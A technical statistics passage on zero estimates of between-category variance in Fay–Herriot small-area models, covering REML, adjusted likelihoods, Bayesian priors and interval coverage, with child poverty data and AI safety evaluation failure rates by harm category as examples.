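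Molina and colleagues also point out that REML can give zero even when this test rejects A = 0. The test weights squared residuals by 1/V_i, while REML weights them by 1/V_i² when A is near zero. If the excess spread is mostly among the small categories, the test can therefore be significant while REML's estimate stays at zero.

The best-known example of a zero estimate comes from experiments at eight US schools, in which researchers measured how much coaching raised students' scores on the SAT, a college admissions test. The estimated effects ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 28, with standard errors of 9 to 18 points. The chi-square statistic is only 4.7 on 7 degrees of freedom, so the observed spread is less than sampling error would typically produce. Morris and Tang include these data among their cases where ML and REML estimate the variance as zero.

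The upper limit for the schools is again high, at a standard deviation between schools of about 13 points, compared with an average effect of about 8. To find this limit when the variances V_i are unequal, we raise A until Σ r_i²/(A + V_i) falls to 2.17. Coaching may have worked equally well in all eight schools, or well in some and not at all in others.

### How often the estimate is zero

The chi-square distribution also gives the probability of a zero estimate. With equal sampling variances, REML gives zero when S ≤ (m − 1)V. Dividing both sides by V + A turns this into

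P(A-hat = 0) = P(χ² ≤ (m − 1)B),

where χ² has m − 1 degrees of freedom and B = V/(V + A) is the true shrinkage factor. If the regression has p coefficients, m − p replaces m − 1.

The next table shows the formula's results for categories with 100 prompts each and a mean failure rate of 4%. The probabilities are approximate because the formula treats failure counts as normally distributed.

| Categories | No real differences (A = 0) | Standard deviation 1 point (A = 1) | Standard deviation 2 points (A = 4) |
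|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61% | 50% | 31% |
| 8 | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| 16 | 55% | 31% | 5% |
| 30 | 53% | 22% | 1% |
| 100 | 52% | 6% | Below 0.01% |

If the true rates are all equal, the observed spread between categories is all noise, and the REML estimate is zero when that spread falls below its average. This happens in only slightly more than half of evaluations, however many categories there are. In the rest, the estimate is positive even though the true rates don't differ.

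With eight categories, a zero estimate is about 3.6 times as likely if A is 0 as if A is 4, but only 1.4 times as likely as if A is 1. An evaluator who thought A = 0 and A = 1 were equally probable should therefore raise the probability of A = 0 only from 50% to 58% after seeing a zero. Morris and Tang show that, with a known mean and k categories, a zero estimate is more likely than a positive one whenever A is at most 2V/(3k). Setting k = 7 to allow for the estimated mean gives a limit of 0.37 in the example, which is a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

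Adding prompts to each category, like adding categories, makes a zero estimate less likely. The probability depends only on the ratio of A to V, so quadrupling the number of prompts has the same effect as quadrupling A. With eight categories and A = 4, the chance of a zero estimate is 41% at 25 prompts per category, 16% at 100 and about 1% at 400. The figure for 25 prompts is rough because the average category would have only one failure.

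How a fixed set of prompts is divided into categories matters less. If A stays at 4, the estimate from 800 prompts is zero 19% of the time with four categories, 16% with eight and 21% with 32. Finer categories provide more rates to compare, but each rate is noisier. The division would matter more if it also changed A, for example by separating a harmful subject from harmless ones that had been in the same category.

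Useful covariates make zero estimates more common, because they reduce A. With eight categories, a covariate that lowers A from 4 to 1 raises the chance of a zero estimate from 16% to 43%. A zero estimate is less worrying with useful covariates than without any, because the categories really are closer to their predictions.

Rubin-Bleuer and You simulated noisier data than Li did. The true A was again 1, but the sampling variances were about 3 to 17 times A. If failure rates are near 4% and vary across categories with a standard deviation of one percentage point, that corresponds to roughly 23 to 115 prompts per category. REML estimated A as zero in 43% of runs with 15 areas, 29% with 45 and 16% with 100, so even 100 categories don't always prevent a zero estimate when each contains little data.

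REML's estimates in these simulations were too high on average, despite the zeros. With 15 areas, the mean estimate was 1.48. Since 43% of the estimates were zero, the positive ones must have averaged about 2.6, well over twice the true value. The formula gives the same average for positive estimates with eight categories of 100 prompts and A = 1. In small evaluations, REML tends to estimate the between-category variance as either zero or too large, so a positive estimate isn't necessarily more trustworthy than a zero.

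Zero estimates are common in official statistics. Li and Lahiri (2010), in *An adjusted maximum likelihood method for solving small area estimation problems*, say standard methods "frequently" produce them. An important example comes from the US Census Bureau's work on child poverty. In *Generalized Maximum Likelihood Method in Linear Mixed Models*, Lahiri and Li estimated A for the poverty rates of children aged 5 to 17 in the 50 states and the District of Columbia, using four covariates that included measures from tax returns and food stamp records. ML and REML gave zero for each year from 1989 to 1992. For 1992, Prasad and Rao's method and Fay and Herriot's method also gave zero. For 1993, all four methods gave positive estimates.

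The switch between 1992 and 1993 doesn't necessarily mean that the states had become less alike. An AI developer who re-estimates A for each new model could see similar switches by chance alone. If A stayed at 1 across two independent evaluations of eight categories with 100 prompts each, one estimate would be zero and the other positive about 48% of the time.

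## What a zero estimate does to rates and intervals

When the estimate of A is zero, each shrinkage factor V_i/(V_i + A) equals 1, so the direct estimates get no weight and every category gets its regression prediction. The eight hypothetical categories have no covariates, so their prediction is the pooled mean. The category with one failure in 100 prompts and the three with six failures each all get a rate of 4.0%.

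### What remains of a category's own result

Molina, Rao and Datta point out in *Adjusted maximum likelihood* that a zero variance estimate gives the direct estimate zero weight in every area, however precise it is. So a category's own result gets no weight whether it has 1,000 prompts or 25. Molina and colleagues add that survey practitioners often prefer to give the direct estimate at least some weight.

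A category's own result still has a little influence on its reported rate, because it is included in the pooled mean. If a developer cut the failures in one of the eight categories from six to three, the estimate of A would still be zero, and the reported rate for that category would fall from 4.0% to 3.6%. The rates for the other seven categories would fall by the same amount, although their own results had not changed.

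With covariates, the reported rates differ between categories only as the covariates predict. If the covariate is an earlier model's failure rate, a category will have a high reported rate when the earlier model did badly there, and a new weakness in a category that used to be safe would hardly show.

The pooled rates may be about as accurate as the direct estimates. If A is really 4, both have an expected squared error of about 3.0 squared percentage points given these counts, averaged over the eight categories. The more serious problem is that the pooled rates appear more precise than they are.

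### The interval shrinks too

The first term of the mean squared error, A·V_i/(A + V_i), is usually the largest, and it is zero when A is zero. An interval based on that term alone then has zero width. Morris and Tang warn that an "unwary data analyst" could claim to be nearly certain that the true rate equals the prediction.

The second term, for the error in the pooled mean, is V/m = 3.84/8 = 0.48. Its square root is 0.69, so the naive 95% interval for every category is 4.0% plus or minus 1.4 points, or 2.6% to 5.4%. A direct estimate with the same sampling variance has an interval of plus or minus 3.8 points. The naive interval is reasonable for the average of the eight categories but not for each category. If A is really 4, the naive interval has, on average, about a 56% chance of containing a category's true rate given these counts. For the category with one failure, the chance is 43%.

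The usual correction for having estimated A adds twice the third term. With A-hat = 0 and equal sampling variances, that term is 2V/m, or 0.96, so the total becomes 0.48 + 1.92 = 2.40 and the interval widens to plus or minus 3.0 points. If A is actually 4, the chance that the interval contains the true rate rises to about 92% on average, and to 84% for the category with one failure.

The correction fixes most of the problem in this example, but its basis is weak. Four fifths of the corrected error comes from a formula for the variance of A-hat that assumes many categories. Analysts normally derive such variances from the curvature of the likelihood at its peak. Morris and Tang point out that this doesn't work when the estimate is zero, because the likelihood is still sloping downward there and has no rounded peak to measure.

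### Child poverty in the US states

Bell's *Accounting for Uncertainty About Variances in Small Area Estimation* (1999) shows the effects of a zero estimate on real data. It examines child poverty rates for the US Census Bureau, with direct estimates from a national household survey. ML and REML estimated the between-area variance as zero four years in a row.

Bell compared the zero estimates with the posterior mean of A, the average of all possible values of A weighted by restricted likelihood. The posterior means for 1989 to 1992 were 1.7, 2.2, 1.6 and 1.6 squared percentage points, which correspond to standard deviations of about 1.3 to 1.5 points for the true state rates around the regression. For 1993, ML gave 0.4, REML gave 1.7 and the posterior mean was 3.4. The mean was so far above the peak because the likelihood had a long right tail in every year.

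The zeros also depended on the sampling variances. The bureau's procedure recalculated each state's sampling variance using the state's predicted poverty rate instead of its measured one. When Bell left out this step, the REML estimate rose from zero to 4.9 for 1989 and to 2.5 for 1990, but remained zero for 1991 and 1992.

Bell argued that a zero estimate has "several unreasonable implications". One is that if the survey covered every household, the regression's handful of covariates would predict every state's child poverty rate exactly. Sampling error would disappear, and with A = 0 there would be no other reason for a state to differ from its prediction. For the eight harm categories, a zero estimate similarly implies that an evaluator who graded unlimited prompts would find exactly the same failure rate in each.

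The pooled rates are defensible if A is very small but not zero, since an A of 0.1 would give each direct estimate a weight of only 0.03. But the likelihood for the eight categories is also compatible with an A of 4 or more, and the naive interval doesn't account for that.

Bell also reported the error variances for four states. The table shows the values in squared percentage points for 1992, when the REML estimate was zero.

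| State | Households sampled | Direct estimate | REML, A treated as known | REML, with correction | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 4,927 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| North Carolina | 2,400 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Indiana | 670 | 9.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Mississippi | 796 | 12.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Treating A as known to be zero makes Indiana's estimate appear more than four times as precise as California's, although the survey reached seven times as many households in California. Bell found that many other states also had lower error variances than California.

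This happens because only the error in the regression coefficients remains when A is zero. That error depends on a state's covariates, not its sample size. It is small for a state with typical tax and food stamp figures and larger for one with unusual figures. Bell says these results would not be surprising if A really were zero.

States also differ widely in how much their own data contribute to their predictions. When A is zero, a state's own share equals the variance of its prediction divided by its sampling variance, roughly two thirds for California and 3% for Indiana. Indiana's low error variance therefore comes almost entirely from other states' data.

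The correction for estimating A doesn't fix the ordering. It raises California's error variance from 1.3 to 2.8, which is higher than the 1.9 for its direct estimate, but raises Indiana's only from 0.3 to 0.6. When the estimate of A is zero, the correction is inversely proportional to the sampling variance, so the most precisely measured states get the largest increase. Bell notes that this makes some sense, because if A is really positive, a precise direct estimate should have had a lot of weight, and ignoring it does more harm than ignoring an imprecise one.

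An AI evaluation with categories of different sizes would produce the same pattern. Suppose four categories have 25 prompts each, four have 400 each, the pooled rate is 4%, and the estimate of A is zero. The corrected interval is plus or minus 1.0 points for a category with 25 prompts and plus or minus 2.1 points for one with 400. A reader would conclude that the evaluator knew more about the categories with less data. For the larger categories, the direct estimate's interval is slightly narrower than the corrected one, at plus or minus 1.9 points.

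The error variances also changed implausibly from one year to the next. In 1993, when the REML estimate of A was 1.7, Indiana's error variance without the correction was 1.8, six times its 1992 value. The state's sample had shrunk only from 670 households to 650, and the sampling variance of its direct estimate had fallen slightly. A developer whose estimate of A switched between zero and a positive value from one model to the next would see similar jumps in its error margins.

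North Carolina's measured child poverty rate for 1992 was 23.0%, which was more than two standard errors of the direct estimate above the regression prediction of 17.7%. The zero estimate of A discarded that difference and gave the state a rate of 17.7%, with a naive interval of plus or minus 1.5 points. Setting A to its posterior mean of 1.6 would have moved the estimate to about 19%. North Carolina's posterior variance was also higher than Indiana's, partly because its measured rate was so far from its prediction. The REML error formulas do not account for such a gap.

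Lahiri and Pramanik (2011), in *Discussion of "Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization"*, found that the REML estimate of the between-state variance was zero again for the 1997 data, which made the shrinkage factor 1 for all four states. The posterior mean of the factor was 0.68 for California, 0.84 for North Carolina, 0.87 for Indiana and 0.92 for Mississippi. California's direct estimate should therefore have had a weight of about a third rather than zero.

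Lahiri and Pramanik also tried a standard approximation based on the likelihood's curvature. It gave California's shrinkage factor a variance of 0.987, but a quantity that must lie between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. The true posterior variance was 0.037.

### Why the intervals are overconfident

Morris and Tang list six problems with estimating A by maximum likelihood and then treating it as known:

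1. Even an unbiased estimate of A leads to too much shrinkage.
2. A normal approximation for the shrinkage factor gives some probability to impossible values, below 0 or above 1.
3. The estimated factor is often exactly 1. No data could justify a posterior mean of 1 unless the analyst was already certain that A was zero.
4. The likelihood for A is skewed to the right, so its peak tends to understate A, and a symmetric approximation overstates the shrinkage.
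5. When the estimate is zero, the estimated variance of the true rate around its prediction is zero too.
6. Even when the estimate is positive, the formula V_i(1 − B_i) leaves out the uncertainty about B_i.

All six make the analyst overconfident. The sixth matters most for categories far from their predictions, because the term missing from the interval is the variance of B_i times the squared distance between the direct estimate and the prediction. If the evaluator considers all values of A equally likely beforehand, B has a posterior variance of about 0.06 for the eight categories. The missing term is about 0.5 squared points for the category with one failure and zero for the two categories at the mean.

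Morris and Tang say that nominal 95% intervals might cover the true rate only 50% to 80% of the time, even when the estimate of the between-category variance A is positive. They simulated 4, 10 and 20 categories with equal sampling variances and a known mean. As A approached zero, the coverage of the maximum likelihood intervals fell to just under 50%, and having more categories didn't help. When A is very small, slightly more than half of the data sets give an estimate of zero. The interval then has no width, so it misses the true rate unless that rate exactly equals the mean.

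This is an extreme case, because an evaluator normally has to estimate the mean and can include the error in that estimate in the interval. If A is tiny, the naive interval of plus or minus 1.4 points is about right. It is too narrow when A is large enough to matter but is estimated as zero.

Coverage can be too low even when zero estimates are rare. In Li's simulations, where REML seldom gave zero, intervals that used only V_i(1 − B_i) had coverage of 88% to 93%. With the full correction, coverage was 91% to 95%, and it was usually lowest in the areas with the highest sampling variances.

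The correction can also make intervals too wide. Chatterjee, Lahiri and Li (2008), in *Parametric bootstrap approximation to the distribution of EBLUP and related prediction intervals*, tested intervals based on Prasad and Rao's estimate of A. Coverage was 83% to 90% without the correction. With it, coverage ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the sampling variances.

The statistician David Cox proposed the uncorrected interval in 1975. He knew its coverage was inaccurate and suggested changing the nominal level to compensate. Yoshimori and Lahiri (2014), in *A second-order efficient empirical Bayes confidence interval*, note that this adjustment may leave the interval undefined when the estimate of A is zero.

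### Why the parametric bootstrap breaks down

Chatterjee and colleagues proposed replacing the usual multiplier of 1.96 with one found by simulation, a method called the parametric bootstrap. The analyst estimates beta and A, then uses the fitted model to generate many artificial data sets. Each contains simulated true rates, drawn around the predictions with variance A-hat, and simulated measurements of them. The analyst estimates beta and A again from each artificial data set and calculates, for each category,

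(simulated true rate − its shrunken estimate)/√(V_i(1 − B_i)),

where B_i uses the new estimate of A. The middle 95% of these ratios gives the two multipliers for the real data. The simulated errors include the effect of having to estimate A, so the multipliers should allow for it. In the simulations by Chatterjee and colleagues, which used Fay and Herriot's estimate of A, the bootstrap intervals covered between 94.5% and 96.2%.

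The proof for the bootstrap interval assumes that the estimate of A is positive. If the estimate from the real data is zero, the simulated true rates all equal their predictions, so the artificial data contain no real differences between categories. The interval for the real data also has zero width, because each multiplier applies to √(V_i(1 − B_i)), which is zero.

A positive estimate doesn't remove the problem, because some of the artificial data sets will still give a zero estimate, which makes the ratio's denominator zero and the ratio infinite or undefined. If moving one failure had raised the REML estimate for the eight categories to 0.73, about 45% of the artificial data sets would give zero. Half of the resulting infinite ratios would be positive and half negative, so both 2.5% cut-offs would be infinite, as would the interval. This happens whenever more than about 5% of the artificial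 data sets give zero. With eight categories, 16% would do so even if A-hat were 4.

*Parametric Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for the Multivariate Fay-Herriot Model* (2020) applies the method to family incomes, with census figures as the true values. For four- and five-person families, the estimate of A was zero, and the ordinary Fay–Herriot model gave no bootstrap intervals. For a third income measure, the estimate was positive but very small, and the model gave intervals with coverage well below 95%.

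A crude remedy is to replace each zero with a small positive number. Lahiri and Pramanik report that the coverage and length of the interval can depend on which number the analyst picks. In the example with A-hat = 0.73, replacing zeros with 0.01 gives an interval of very roughly plus or minus 13 percentage points, and replacing them with 0.001 gives about plus or minus 40. Both intervals are too wide to be useful for a failure rate near 4%, and we have no reason in the data to prefer one number to the other.

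Li's simulations show that even rare zeros can make bootstrap intervals too long. With REML, the bootstrap intervals contained the true value 96% to 98% of the time. When the sampling variances were similar across areas, they were longer on average than the direct intervals in every group of areas. For an area with a sampling variance of 0.7, the bootstrap interval averaged 3.44 in length and the direct interval 3.28. An analyst would have done better to report the direct estimates and intervals.

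## Estimators that keep the variance above zero

For the eight hypothetical categories, the REML estimate of A is zero, but the likelihood falls slowly as A increases. Adjusted likelihood methods move the peak of the likelihood above zero, and Bayesian methods average over all values of A. Both give each category's own result some weight, but with eight categories the amount depends heavily on which method the evaluator picks.

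### Multiplying the likelihood by A

An adjusted likelihood is the likelihood of A multiplied by a factor h(A) that equals zero at A = 0. If there are enough categories, the product also falls toward zero as A becomes very large, so it peaks at a positive value of A. The evaluator uses that value as the estimate of A and calculates the shrinkage factors as usual.

The simplest factor is A itself, which Morris and Tang apply to the REML likelihood. For the eight categories, the logarithm of the product is, apart from a constant,

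log A − 3.5 log(A + 3.84) − 13/(A + 3.84).

It peaks where

1/A − 3.5/(A + 3.84) + 13/(A + 3.84)² = 0.

Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation with one positive solution, A = 4.28. The shrinkage factor is then 3.84/8.12, or 0.47, so each direct estimate gets a weight of 0.53 instead of zero.

Morris and Tang multiply the likelihood by A because the best estimate of a true rate depends on the mean of B_i, and the peak of a lopsided curve can be far from its mean. They approximate the curve for B_i with a beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1. Multiplying a beta density by B(1 − B) moves its peak exactly to its mean. In terms of A, this is the same as multiplying the likelihood by A, whatever the value of V_i, so one estimate of A works for every category.

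This derivation starts from a flat prior on A, which treats all positive values as equally plausible before the evaluator sees any data. Morris (2011) stresses in *Rejoinder* that the curve multiplied by A is only a tool for approximating an average. He chose the flat prior because the resulting estimates perform well over repeated samples. When all sampling variances are equal, the exact Bayesian estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the direct estimates, whatever the true rates are.

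In the simulations where coverage of the maximum likelihood intervals fell below 50%, the intervals that Morris and Tang calculated with this method contained the true rate at least 95% of the time, within simulation error. As the true rates became more alike, coverage of Morris and Tang's intervals rose well above 95%, so they were wider than necessary.

The factor A strongly influences the result when there are few categories. If the categories have equal sampling variances and the mean is estimated, the direct estimate gets a weight of at least 2/(m − 1), which is 0.29 with eight categories and 0.67 with four. This minimum applies even if every category has the same measured rate.

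### Milder adjustments

Li and Lahiri also multiply by A, but they use the profile likelihood, which is the ordinary likelihood of A with beta set to its best-fitting value at each A. ML maximises this same likelihood. It gives relatively more weight to small values of A than the REML likelihood does, which partly offsets the increase from multiplying by A. For the eight categories, the estimate of A is 3.27 and the direct weight is 0.46.

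Lahiri and Pramanik consider multiplying by a power of A, A^q, where q = 0 gives REML and q = 1 gives Morris and Tang's method. They show that the bias of the estimated shrinkage factor, divided by its variance, is approximately

(1/B_i)(1 − q/(1 − B_i)).

This is zero when q equals 1 − B_i, the weight the direct estimate should have. The evaluator doesn't know that weight, so Lahiri and Pramanik suggest q = 0.5 as a compromise, which gives a direct weight of 0.37 for the eight categories. In their simulations, √A usually gave less bias than A. Morris replied that powers below 1 might make intervals too narrow, especially when A is large.

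Yoshimori and Lahiri designed a factor that changes the likelihood as little as possible:

h(A) = {arctan[Σ A/(A + V_i)]}^(1/m).

It is zero at A = 0 but rises very steeply. With eight categories, it stays between 0.95 and 1.05 for every A above 0.43, so it hardly changes the curve in that range. Applying it to the REML likelihood for the eight categories gives an estimate of 0.56 and a direct weight of 0.13.

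Hirose and Lahiri (2018), in *Estimating Variance of Random Effects to Solve Multiple Problems Simultaneously*, aim for a nearly unbiased estimate of each shrinkage factor B_i. A factor h(A) shifts the average estimate of B_i by an amount that depends on the slope of log h(A). This shift cancels the bias from the curved relationship between B_i and A when the slope is 1/(A + V_i), so the right factor is A + V_i. For categories with equal sampling variances and no covariates, this factor alone gives James and Stein's formula, and a direct weight of 0.26 for the eight categories. But the factor is not zero at A = 0, so the estimate of A could still be zero. Hirose and Lahiri therefore also multiply by the arctangent factor, which raises the weight to 0.29.

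Hirose and Lahiri's factor depends on V_i, so each category gets its own estimate of A, although the model has only one A. In the 1992 child poverty data, where REML gives zero, the estimates of A are 0.72 for California and 0.10 for Washington, DC. California's direct estimate gets a weight of 0.28, and DC's gets 0.003. Morris had already objected to making a prior depend on sample size, because collecting more data would then change the prior. Hirose and Lahiri's factor is a bias correction, not a prior, but an evaluator would still have to explain why one quantity has several estimates.

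In their simulation of 15 states, REML estimated A as zero 12.4% of the time, although the true A equaled the median sampling variance. For the three states they list, REML overestimated the shrinkage factors by 7% to 20% on average, while the new method underestimated them by 3% to 6%. The two methods gave about equally accurate shrunken estimates.

### The choice of method decides the answer

The table shows the results of these methods on the same 32 failures. The last two columns show the reported rates for the category with one failure and for the three categories with six failures each.

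| Method | Estimate of A | Direct weight | One failure | Six failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REML | 0 | 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Yoshimori–Lahiri, REML likelihood | 0.56 | 0.13 | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Hirose–Lahiri | 1.57 | 0.29 | 3.1% | 4.6% |
| √A times REML likelihood | 2.23 | 0.37 | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| Li–Lahiri | 3.27 | 0.46 | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| Morris–Tang | 4.28 | 0.53 | 2.4% | 5.1% |

Depending on the method, the worst categories are estimated to fail either as often as the best one or more than twice as often. The likelihood is too flat for the data to show which method is right. A developer who chose the method after seeing the results could report anything from 4.0% to 5.1% for the worst categories. The evaluator should choose the method in advance and use it for every model. When the estimate of A is zero or close to it, the evaluator should also report results from at least one other method.

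The disagreement becomes smaller with more categories. If 30 categories had the same variance in their measured rates as these eight, Morris and Tang's method would give a direct weight of 0.25. With 100 categories the weight would be 0.13, much closer to REML's zero.

### Replacing only the zeros

Rubin-Bleuer and You's *Comparison of some positive variance estimators for the Fay-Herriot small area model* proposes a rule called MIX. The evaluator keeps the REML estimate if it is positive and otherwise substitutes an adjusted likelihood estimate. Rubin-Bleuer and You use Li and Lahiri's, which gives the eight categories a direct weight of 0.46.

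MIX limits the upward bias because it changes the estimate only when the REML estimate is zero, but this creates a jump. Moving one failure from a category with four to one with six would raise the REML estimate to 0.73. MIX would keep that estimate, so the direct weight would fall from 0.46 to 0.16. MIX would therefore shrink the rates more even though the measured rates were further apart. Li and Lahiri's own method would instead raise the weight from 0.46 to 0.51. The jump makes MIX awkward for comparing successive models, since a small change in the counts could greatly change every reported rate.

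### Averaging over A

A fully Bayesian analysis uses a distribution for A instead of a single estimate. Before seeing the data, the evaluator chooses a prior, which gives a weight to each possible value of A. Multiplying the prior by the REML likelihood and rescaling the result gives the posterior distribution of A. The evaluator then calculates the shrunken estimates for each value of A and averages them, using the posterior as weights.

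With equal sampling variances and a flat prior on A, Morris and Tang give an exact formula for the average shrinkage factor. For no covariates it is

E(B) = (m − 3)V/S · P(χ²_(m−1) ≤ S/V)/P(χ²_(m−3) ≤ S/V),

where the subscripts are degrees of freedom. The first part is James and Stein's shrinkage factor, 0.74 for the eight categories. The ratio of probabilities is 0.72, and it keeps the result below 1. The average shrinkage factor is therefore 0.53, and the direct weight is 0.47.

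The posterior variance of a true rate also includes the uncertainty about A. With equal sampling variances, it is

V(1 − E(B)) + E(B)·V/m + Var(B)·(y_i − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the average measured rate. The last term is the one that the usual plug-in intervals leave out. For the eight categories, an approximate 95% interval is plus or minus 2.8 points for the two categories with four failures and 3.2 points for the one with a single failure, compared with 1.4 for the naive interval and 3.8 for the direct estimate. Most of the precision that pooling seemed to provide came from ignoring the uncertainty about A.

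### Choosing a prior

A flat prior on A gives more weight to larger values of √A, the standard deviation of the true rates. It makes a standard deviation between 2 and 2.8 points (A from 4 to 8) as likely as one between 0 and 2 (A from 0 to 4). With this prior, the posterior probability that A is above 4 is 46% for the eight categories, even though the likelihood peaks at zero. A flat prior on √A gives less weight to large values of A.

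Neither flat prior integrates to a finite value, so the posterior is a proper distribution only if the data contain enough information. With no covariates, a flat prior on A requires at least four categories, and a flat prior on √A requires at least three.

An evaluator with results from earlier models can instead use a half-normal prior on √A, the positive half of a normal curve centred at zero. With a scale of 2 points, it puts about 95% probability on standard deviations below 4 points. A half-t prior has a similar shape but a thicker tail, so it gives more probability to unusually large differences. The half-Cauchy, which is the half-t with one degree of freedom, has the thickest tail of the half-t priors in common use.

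Another option is an inverse gamma prior on A, whose density is proportional to A^(−a−1)·exp(−b/A). Analysts often set a and b to a tiny number such as 0.001, believing this makes the prior uninformative. As a and b approach zero, the prior approaches 1/A, which puts nearly all its weight near A = 0. Morris and Tang warn that 1/A gives full shrinkage whatever the data are and must be avoided.

The table shows the average direct weight for the eight categories under each prior.

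| Prior | Direct weight |
|---|---|
| Flat on A | 0.47 |
| Flat on √A | 0.28 |
| Half-normal on √A, scale 5 points | 0.27 |
| Half-normal on √A, scale 2 points | 0.21 |
| Half-normal on √A, scale 1 point | 0.13 |
| Half-Cauchy on √A, scale 2 points | 0.21 |
| Inverse gamma on A, a = b = 0.001, rates in percentage points | 0.10 |
| Inverse gamma on A, a = b = 0.001, rates as proportions | 0.65 |

The last two rows use the same data and settings and differ only in whether the evaluator records a failure rate as 4 or as 0.04. Recording rates as proportions divides A by 10,000, so a value of b that is tiny for percentage points is large for proportions, and the prior then rules out small values of A. This dependence on units makes the prior unsuitable as a default.

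The half-normal results also depend on the scale, but evaluators can interpret a scale and argue for or against it. Choosing a scale of 2 points means assuming that the true rates of harm categories rarely have a standard deviation above 4 points. With eight categories, this assumption influences the result about as much as the new data do. If evaluators can check it against earlier results, a half-normal prior on √A with a stated scale is a better choice than an adjustment factor. If there are no earlier results, they should report results for two or three scales.

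### A check on child poverty data

Lahiri and Pramanik tested how well Morris and Tang's adjusted likelihood method approximates the exact Bayesian answer under a flat prior. In the 1997 child poverty data, REML gives every state a shrinkage factor of 1.00. For California, the adjusted likelihood gave 0.60 and the exact answer was 0.68, so the state's direct estimate got a weight of 0.40 instead of 0.32.

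The approximation was closer for states with less data. It gave 0.81 for North Carolina, 0.85 for Indiana and 0.91 for Mississippi, each within 0.03 of the exact value. It also estimated the variance of California's shrinkage factor as 0.041, close to the exact 0.037.

REML produced too much shrinkage even when its variance estimate was positive. For 1993, California's shrinkage factor was 0.56 with REML and 0.47 with the exact calculation. The adjusted method produced too little shrinkage, with a factor of 0.37, which was slightly further from the exact value than REML's. So for California, the adjusted method clearly improved on REML when the REML variance estimate was zero, but not when it was positive.

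These comparisons test only how closely the approximation matches the exact answer under the flat prior, because the true poverty rates are unknown. A different prior would give a different exact answer. The exact calculation is easy because A is a single number, so a computer can average over it quickly. An evaluator who accepts the flat prior therefore has little reason to use the approximation for one small evaluation, although its speed helps in simulations that repeat the analysis thousands of times.

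### The price of a positive estimate

A method that can never give zero will overestimate A when the true rates are equal. With few categories, it may also overestimate A when the rates differ. The next table shows the average estimates from simulations by Rubin-Bleuer and You, where the true A was 1.

| Method | 15 areas | 45 areas | 100 areas | 15 areas, when REML gives zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
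| REML | 1.48 | 1.21 | 1.07 | 0 |
| Li–Lahiri | 2.80 | 1.88 | 1.49 | 1.80 |
| MIX | 2.28 | 1.48 | 1.17 | 1.80 |
| Yoshimori–Lahiri, REML likelihood | 1.66 | 1.24 | 1.08 | 0.27 |
| Yoshimori–Lahiri, profile likelihood | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

With 15 areas, Li and Lahiri's estimate was nearly three times the true value on average. Yoshimori and Lahiri's factor caused much less upward bias, but it barely solved the problem of zero estimates. When REML gave zero, the factor produced positive but tiny estimates, which became smaller as the number of areas grew. Rubin-Bleuer and You conclude that this factor changes the likelihood too little to improve much on REML.

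The bias in A had little effect on the accuracy of the area estimates when there were many areas. With 100 areas, the average squared errors under the five methods were within about 2% of each other. The bias can increase the error much more with eight categories. The table below gives the expected squared error per category, in squared percentage points, for eight categories of 100 prompts with a fixed sampling variance of 3.84.

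| Method | Equal true rates (A = 0) | A = 1 | A = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled mean for every category | 0.48 | 1.36 | 3.98 |
| REML | 0.78 | 1.46 | 2.54 |
| Li–Lahiri | 1.41 | 1.78 | 2.48 |
| Morris–Tang | 1.63 | 1.97 | 2.59 |
| Direct estimates | 3.84 | 3.84 | 3.84 |

If the true rates are equal, Morris and Tang's method has about twice REML's squared error and more than three times that of the pooled mean. If A is 4, all three methods that estimate A are about equally accurate. So in these cases, the adjusted methods improve the reported rates very little on average over repeated evaluations. They help mainly with the intervals, and in evaluations where REML estimates A as zero.

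Given a zero estimate for the eight categories, Li and Lahiri's method has a smaller expected error than pooling if A is above about 1.15, which is a standard deviation of 1.1 points between true rates. It reduces the expected squared error from 3.0 to 2.2 if A is 4, but raises it from 0.5 to 1.2 if A is zero. The gain and loss are similar in size, so the choice depends on whether the evaluator believes that the true rates differ by more than about a point.

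A positive estimate of A doesn't guarantee an accurate error margin either. Rubin-Bleuer and You looked separately at the simulated data sets in which REML gave zero. With 100 areas, the usual formula for the squared error under Li and Lahiri's method gave estimates 66% to 92% too low in those cases, because it subtracted far too large a correction for the upward bias in the estimate of A. The best-performing formula for MIX gave estimates between 22% too low and 2% too high. An evaluator who uses an adjusted likelihood therefore has to choose the error formula just as carefully.

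### The case for accepting zero

Some statisticians prefer to pool when the data show no clear differences. Datta, Hall and Mandal (2011), in *Model Selection by Testing for the Presence of Small-Area Effects*, proposed testing whether A is zero before estimating it. The analyst uses the regression prediction for every area if the test doesn't reject A = 0, and the ordinary Fay–Herriot estimates if it does. When the true rates are nearly equal, estimating A only adds noise, and the table of squared errors shows how much pooling can reduce the error.

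Molina and colleagues examined this procedure with 15 areas and equal sampling variances. Testing at significance levels below 20% gave more accurate estimates than REML when A was less than a tenth of the sampling variance. For categories with 100 prompts and a mean failure rate of 4%, A is that small when the standard deviation of the true rates is below about 0.6 percentage points. At significance levels of 20% or more, the procedure performed almost the same as REML. Li and Lahiri's method was clearly less accurate than both when A was small.

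Molina and colleagues also used the test to calculate error margins. When A was less than a fifth of the sampling variance, the squared error estimated with the usual REML correction was off by more than 50% on average, because the correction added a large allowance for estimating A. They dropped that allowance whenever a test at the 20% level did not reject A = 0, which reduced the average error to about 10% for most values of A. However, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, especially when A was a fifth of the sampling variance, because the intervals can be too narrow when the test misses real differences between categories.

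The test often misses such differences when there are few categories. With eight categories, the 5% test detects an A of 4 in only 44% of evaluations and an A of 1 in 13%. Testing at the 20% level raises these figures to 68% and 35%, but rejects A = 0 in a fifth of the evaluations where the true rates are equal. With 30 categories, the 5% test would detect an A of 4 about 87% of the time.

The test also cannot correct a zero estimate when the categories have equal sampling variances and no covariates. With eight categories, REML gives zero only when S/V is at most 7, and a test at the 20% level rejects only when S/V is above 9.8, so the test never rejects after a zero estimate. Failing to reject A = 0 therefore adds no evidence for pooling in that case. The test changes the result only when REML gives a small positive estimate, which it replaces with zero, giving full pooling.

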